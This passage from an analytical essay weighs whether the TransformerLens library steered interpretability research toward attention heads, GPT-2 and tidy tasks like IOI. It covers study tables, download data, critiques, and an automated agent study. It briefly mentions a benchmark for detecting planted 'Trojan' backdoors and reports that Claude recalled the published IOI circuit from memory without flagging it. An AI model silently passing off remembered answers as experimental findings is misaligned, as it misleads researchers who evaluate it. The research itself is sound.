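| Lieberum and colleagues | 2023 | Chinchilla (70 billion) | Multiple choice | Heads, MLP layers | Other (private model) |
| McGrath and colleagues | 2023 | Chinchilla family (7 billion) | Factual recall | Whole layers | Other (private model) |
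| Zhang and Nanda | 2023 | GPT-2 small to GPT-J (6 billion) | IOI, facts, arithmetic, greater-than | Heads, MLP layers | TransformerLens |
| Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues | 2025 | Open models up to 14 billion | Any short prompt | Learned features | TransformerLens or nnsight |
| Haklay and colleagues | 2026 | GPT-2 small to LLaMA-7B | IOI and four others | Heads, MLP layers | TransformerLens |
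| Liu and Chen | 2026 | Four models up to 7 billion | Pronouns, verb agreement | Directions, whole vectors | TransformerLens |

In 2022 and 2023, users of the library studied smaller models than researchers using other software. Three of the four used no model larger than GPT-2 small, while the three studies with other software used models of 1.5, 7 and 70 billion parameters. But two of those three came from Google DeepMind, which studied its own models on its own hardware. In 2025 and 2026, every library user in the table worked with models of at least 7 billion parameters.

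Individual heads appear in five of the seven studies that used the library and in two of the six that didn't. If the choice of software and the choice of heads were unrelated, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would still occur about 21% of the time. Of the 143 components in the six circuits that Haklay and colleagues collected, 139 are heads. However, they chose studies that described each component's role, and a head's attention pattern makes its role easier to describe.

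The IOI task appears in four of the seven studies that used the library and in none of the six that did not. Four of those six came out before anyone had published the task, so only two DeepMind papers are left for comparison.

These thirteen studies are a small, hand-picked sample, and several share authors. Nanda, for example, co-wrote both the study of best practices and the Chinchilla study. Researchers who already wanted to examine the heads of GPT-2 also had good reason to pick a library built for that purpose, so the table would look much the same if they had chosen the software to suit the subject. The table is consistent with the library having a moderate influence on which components researchers studied, or none.

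### Downloads, citations and the gallery

DepScope, a site that tracks software packages, listed 19,775 weekly downloads of TransformerLens on 17 April 2026, the day version 3.0 came out, and 19,350 on 30 April. At that rate, the package gets about a million downloads a year.

The number of users is certainly far smaller than the number of downloads. *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, a guide to the main Python package index, warns that download counts are highly inaccurate. Local caches lower them, unofficial mirrors can raise or lower them, and scripts can inflate them. A Colab notebook usually reinstalls its packages in every new session, so one student working through a course may account for dozens of downloads. Other tools install TransformerLens automatically, even for people who never write a hook. The figures show that the library is in regular use, but not how many people use it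 for patching.

Citation counts have a similar problem, because they don't distinguish papers that used TransformerLens from papers that cite it for other reasons. Haklay and colleagues cite it because they built their agent's tools with it. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) cite it as an example of software that is too demanding for beginners, and they run their website on different infrastructure.

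The TransformerLens gallery lists eight research papers involving the library. Only two are mainly about patching or finding circuits: the docstring study and the ACDC paper. The others include work on how small networks learn arithmetic, a study that uses probes to search for interpretable neurons, a study of a model trained on the board game Othello, and a refined version of the logit lens. The hooks that make patching easy also make it easy to save activations for a probe, so the library doesn't favor one method.

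The gallery is a weak sample too. The maintainers chose the papers, all eight date from about the library's first year, and Nanda is an author of five. It is better evidence of what the library could do in 2023 than of what most users did with it later.

### The reasons researchers gave

Wang and colleagues cited language and the simplicity of the algorithm as reasons for choosing IOI. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, from May 2026, gives more practical reasons. Its researchers wanted a task that GPT-2 small sometimes fails, with an easy-to-score single-token answer, a template they could vary controllably, and earlier studies to compare with. They kept the model small so that everything would run on a laptop and they could read every prompt. Running the model on 300 prompts and saving its activations took about ten minutes on a MacBook Pro.

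They loaded the model with TransformerLens but didn't give the library as a reason for any of these choices. Cheap hardware and a large existing literature explain why they used GPT-2 small. The library didn't limit them to it, since version 3.0 had already extended support to about 9,000 models by then.

A different tool, Neuronpedia, did affect one of their decisions. They studied the residual stream entering layer 8 partly because it should already contain information about the candidate names, and partly because Neuronpedia's catalogue of sparse autoencoder features was especially thorough for that layer. A stated reason like this would show that a tool influenced research, though in this case the tool was a catalogue of features and the choice was fairly minor.

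The study also shows that researchers can still find new behaviour in a familiar task. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", compared with 19 of the other 255. One feature, labelled as relating to cryptographic keys, was about 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones, which suggested that the model was confusing two meanings of the word.

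Three checks counted against that explanation. Removing the feature didn't improve accuracy on the "keys" prompts, which fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. A classifier trained on the raw residual stream predicted failures as well as one trained on the top 100 features. And when the researchers generated new sets of prompts with five random seeds, this feature ranked first in only one of them, although the "keys" prompts failed at least 75% of the time in every set.

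The object phrases came from the original IOI lists, which researchers had treated as interchangeable. Any word other than the two names counts as a failure here, so the model may often have continued "gave the keys to" with a word like "the", which would not affect the logit difference between the names. The result is compatible with the IOI circuit working normally on these prompts, but it shows that a heavily studied task can have a large quirk that the usual metric would not detect.

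One paper used path patching because the method was widely accepted. This shows how a method can stay in use because it is already the default, but not whether software or something else first made it popular.

The best direct evidence that the library limited anyone is that users complained to Meyer about missing models. He didn't report whether these users then changed software, wrote their own code or settled for a supported model. Only the last would mean the library had steered their research.

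### Other causes of the same pattern

Free model weights explain much of the preference for GPT-2. Vig and colleagues and Meng and colleagues had both patched versions of it before the library existed. Its small size also attracts people with no interest in patching. Transformer Explainer, an educational website, runs GPT-2 live in the user's browser. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a browser tool has to give up scale to let people run their own prompts.

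An obvious source of the emphasis on heads is Anthropic's 2021 paper on the residual stream, which analysed what individual heads do, mostly in small models without MLP layers. Nanda was one of its authors, and TransformerLens follows the paper's description of a transformer. The emphasis on heads therefore predates the library, which may have spread it to people who never read the paper.

Redwood contributed the indirect object identification (IOI) study and path patching, and probably didn't need EasyTransformer for either. Once the study was public, it gave newcomers a worked example with a known answer, and they could have copied its approach in any library.

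The library's influence is much harder to separate from that of training and mentoring programmes such as ARENA, which taught with it. These programmes would have needed other software or a smaller syllabus without the library, and they also increased the number of people who learned it. Separate estimates of their influence therefore wouldn't mean much.

Activation patching itself came from the causal-inference tradition. When Haklay et al. describe the method, they credit it to Vig et al. and Geiger et al. and cite TransformerLens only for the implementation. The causal-inference tradition continued independently of TransformerLens and produced its own library, pyvene.

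Finally, patching requires tidy prompts with any software. Lincroft and colleagues' tool doesn't use TransformerLens, but they also need matched prompts with single-token continuations, and they note that even the logit lens rules out most naturally written text. Their running example about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum is as tidy as IOI, and Vig and colleagues' 2020 comparison of "he" with "she" was too.

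TransformerLens probably let more people run activation patching sweeps over attention heads and made those sweeps easier to reproduce in the same models. It is less likely to have created the preference for short prompts with one right answer, because activation patching itself encourages such prompts and the preference appeared before the library did.

### The complaint about tidy tasks

Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, made the best-known criticism of the field's choice of tasks in his blog series, the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, which he discussed on the AXRP podcast in May 2023. He objected that researchers rarely explained how they picked their tasks, so readers couldn't tell whether they had tried several and reported only the one that worked.

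His deeper objection was that the tasks had simple solutions a person could program. Someone who studies such a task already has a good guess at the mechanism and only has to look for it. But people train neural networks mainly for problems nobody knows how to program, so they have no such guess. Casper concluded that success on toy tasks is poor evidence that the same approach will find dangerous flaws in advanced systems. He preferred tests with practical value, and had helped develop a benchmark for testing whether interpretability tools can find "Trojans", hidden behaviours deliberately planted in a network.

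Casper's complaint about unexplained choices is a little unfair to Wang and colleagues, who explained why they chose IOI. But one of their reasons was that a simple algorithm solves it, which was what worried Casper. Several of the other studies he criticised were of image-recognition networks and dated from 2020 or earlier. The habit was therefore well established before TransformerLens existed, so the library can't have caused it, though it may have helped to prolong it.

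Some readers of the posts defended toy problems, arguing that many sciences have solved simplified problems first and then applied the resulting theories to real ones. They added that immature methods need easy test problems, and that researchers can discard whatever fails to scale. Casper agreed that exploratory work was valuable but objected to it taking up most of the field's effort.

The Chinchilla study partly supports both sides. The methods for finding heads worked in a much larger model, but the explanation of those heads was less reliable. The task was still constrained, with four possible answers.

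By 2025 the criticism had support from within the field. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) discuss it as "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see, and note that work had centred on three families of models. Their co-authors include Casper, but also Nanda, Conmy and Heimersheim, who had written much of the early patching research and teaching material. Co-authorship of such a large paper doesn't prove that each of them endorses every point.

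Nanda's own priorities had also changed. By July 2024 he considered his problem list fairly out of date, partly because it left out sparse autoencoders. Using learned features changes what researchers intervene on, but it doesn't by itself make the tasks less tidy, as the sparse-feature study of IOI shows.

### Machines that remember the circuit, and a website for beginners

The small number of well-studied circuits became a practical problem once researchers tried to automate circuit analysis. Haklay and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 tools built on TransformerLens for the logit lens, attention patterns and activation patching. Nanda's exploratory demo had used all three about three years earlier. For each component of a known circuit, the agent proposed hypotheses, designed prompts, ran experiments and wrote an explanation, making an average of 14.2 tool calls. GPT-5 then judged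 whether the explanation matched the one human researchers had published.

The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass. Claude could also give some of the answers from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the IOI circuit without providing any experimental results, it still listed the heads. The printed answer puts 16 heads in the right classes, including all four S-inhibition heads and all four induction heads, but wrongly adds heads 1.4 and 2.2 to the duplicate token class.

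Claude didn't mention recognising the task during the experiments, and most of its explanations avoided the original terms, so the problem would have been easy to miss. To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Performance dropped substantially once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so Claude was using the evidence to some extent. With less noise, performance barely changed, perhaps because Claude remembered the circuit or because the pattern was still visible in the noisy results.

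Matching the published explanation is an imperfect test even without memorisation, because the explanation may be wrong. Earlier researchers had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous token head, but on 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that doesn't need a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They score a grouping from −1 to 1, based on whether heads are more interchangeable within their own group than with heads in other groups. The published IOI classes scored 0.21, against −0.28 for random groups, which gives some independent support to Wang and colleagues' work. The published classes for a task about the colours of objects scored only 0.02. The agent's own groupings averaged 0.03 on IOI,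 better than random but well below the published classes.

People without technical training can now run patching experiments on the PatchLens website. A user types two prompts and sees a grid of the model's layers and the prompt's tokens for each. Dragging a cell from one grid to the other patches that activation. In the main example, moving a layer-20 state from the Eiffel Tower prompt to the Colosseum prompt makes Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answer "Paris" instead of "Rome". The models run on NDIF, the remote cluster that nnsight also uses, so teaching the method no longer depends on TransformerLens or small models.

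Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer in a study of 61 non-experts. PatchLens users answered an average of 7.44 out of 13 questions correctly, and Transformer Explainer users 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.78 to 0.34, so the comparison was inconclusive, though it rules out any sizeable advantage for PatchLens. The questions covered how language models generate text in general, so the scores don't show how well anyone learned patching. PatchLens users experimented more, with 21 of 32 writing at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 Transformer Explainer users.

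In an earlier workshop, 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens in a notebook, and most found something potentially interesting in their own prompts. They had little trouble asking questions or writing single prompts, but they struggled to design experiments that would show whether a finding was general. PatchLens removes the need to program, but it patches one layer and one position in one pair of prompts at a time, so a user who wants a general conclusion still has to choose the prompts and plan the comparison.
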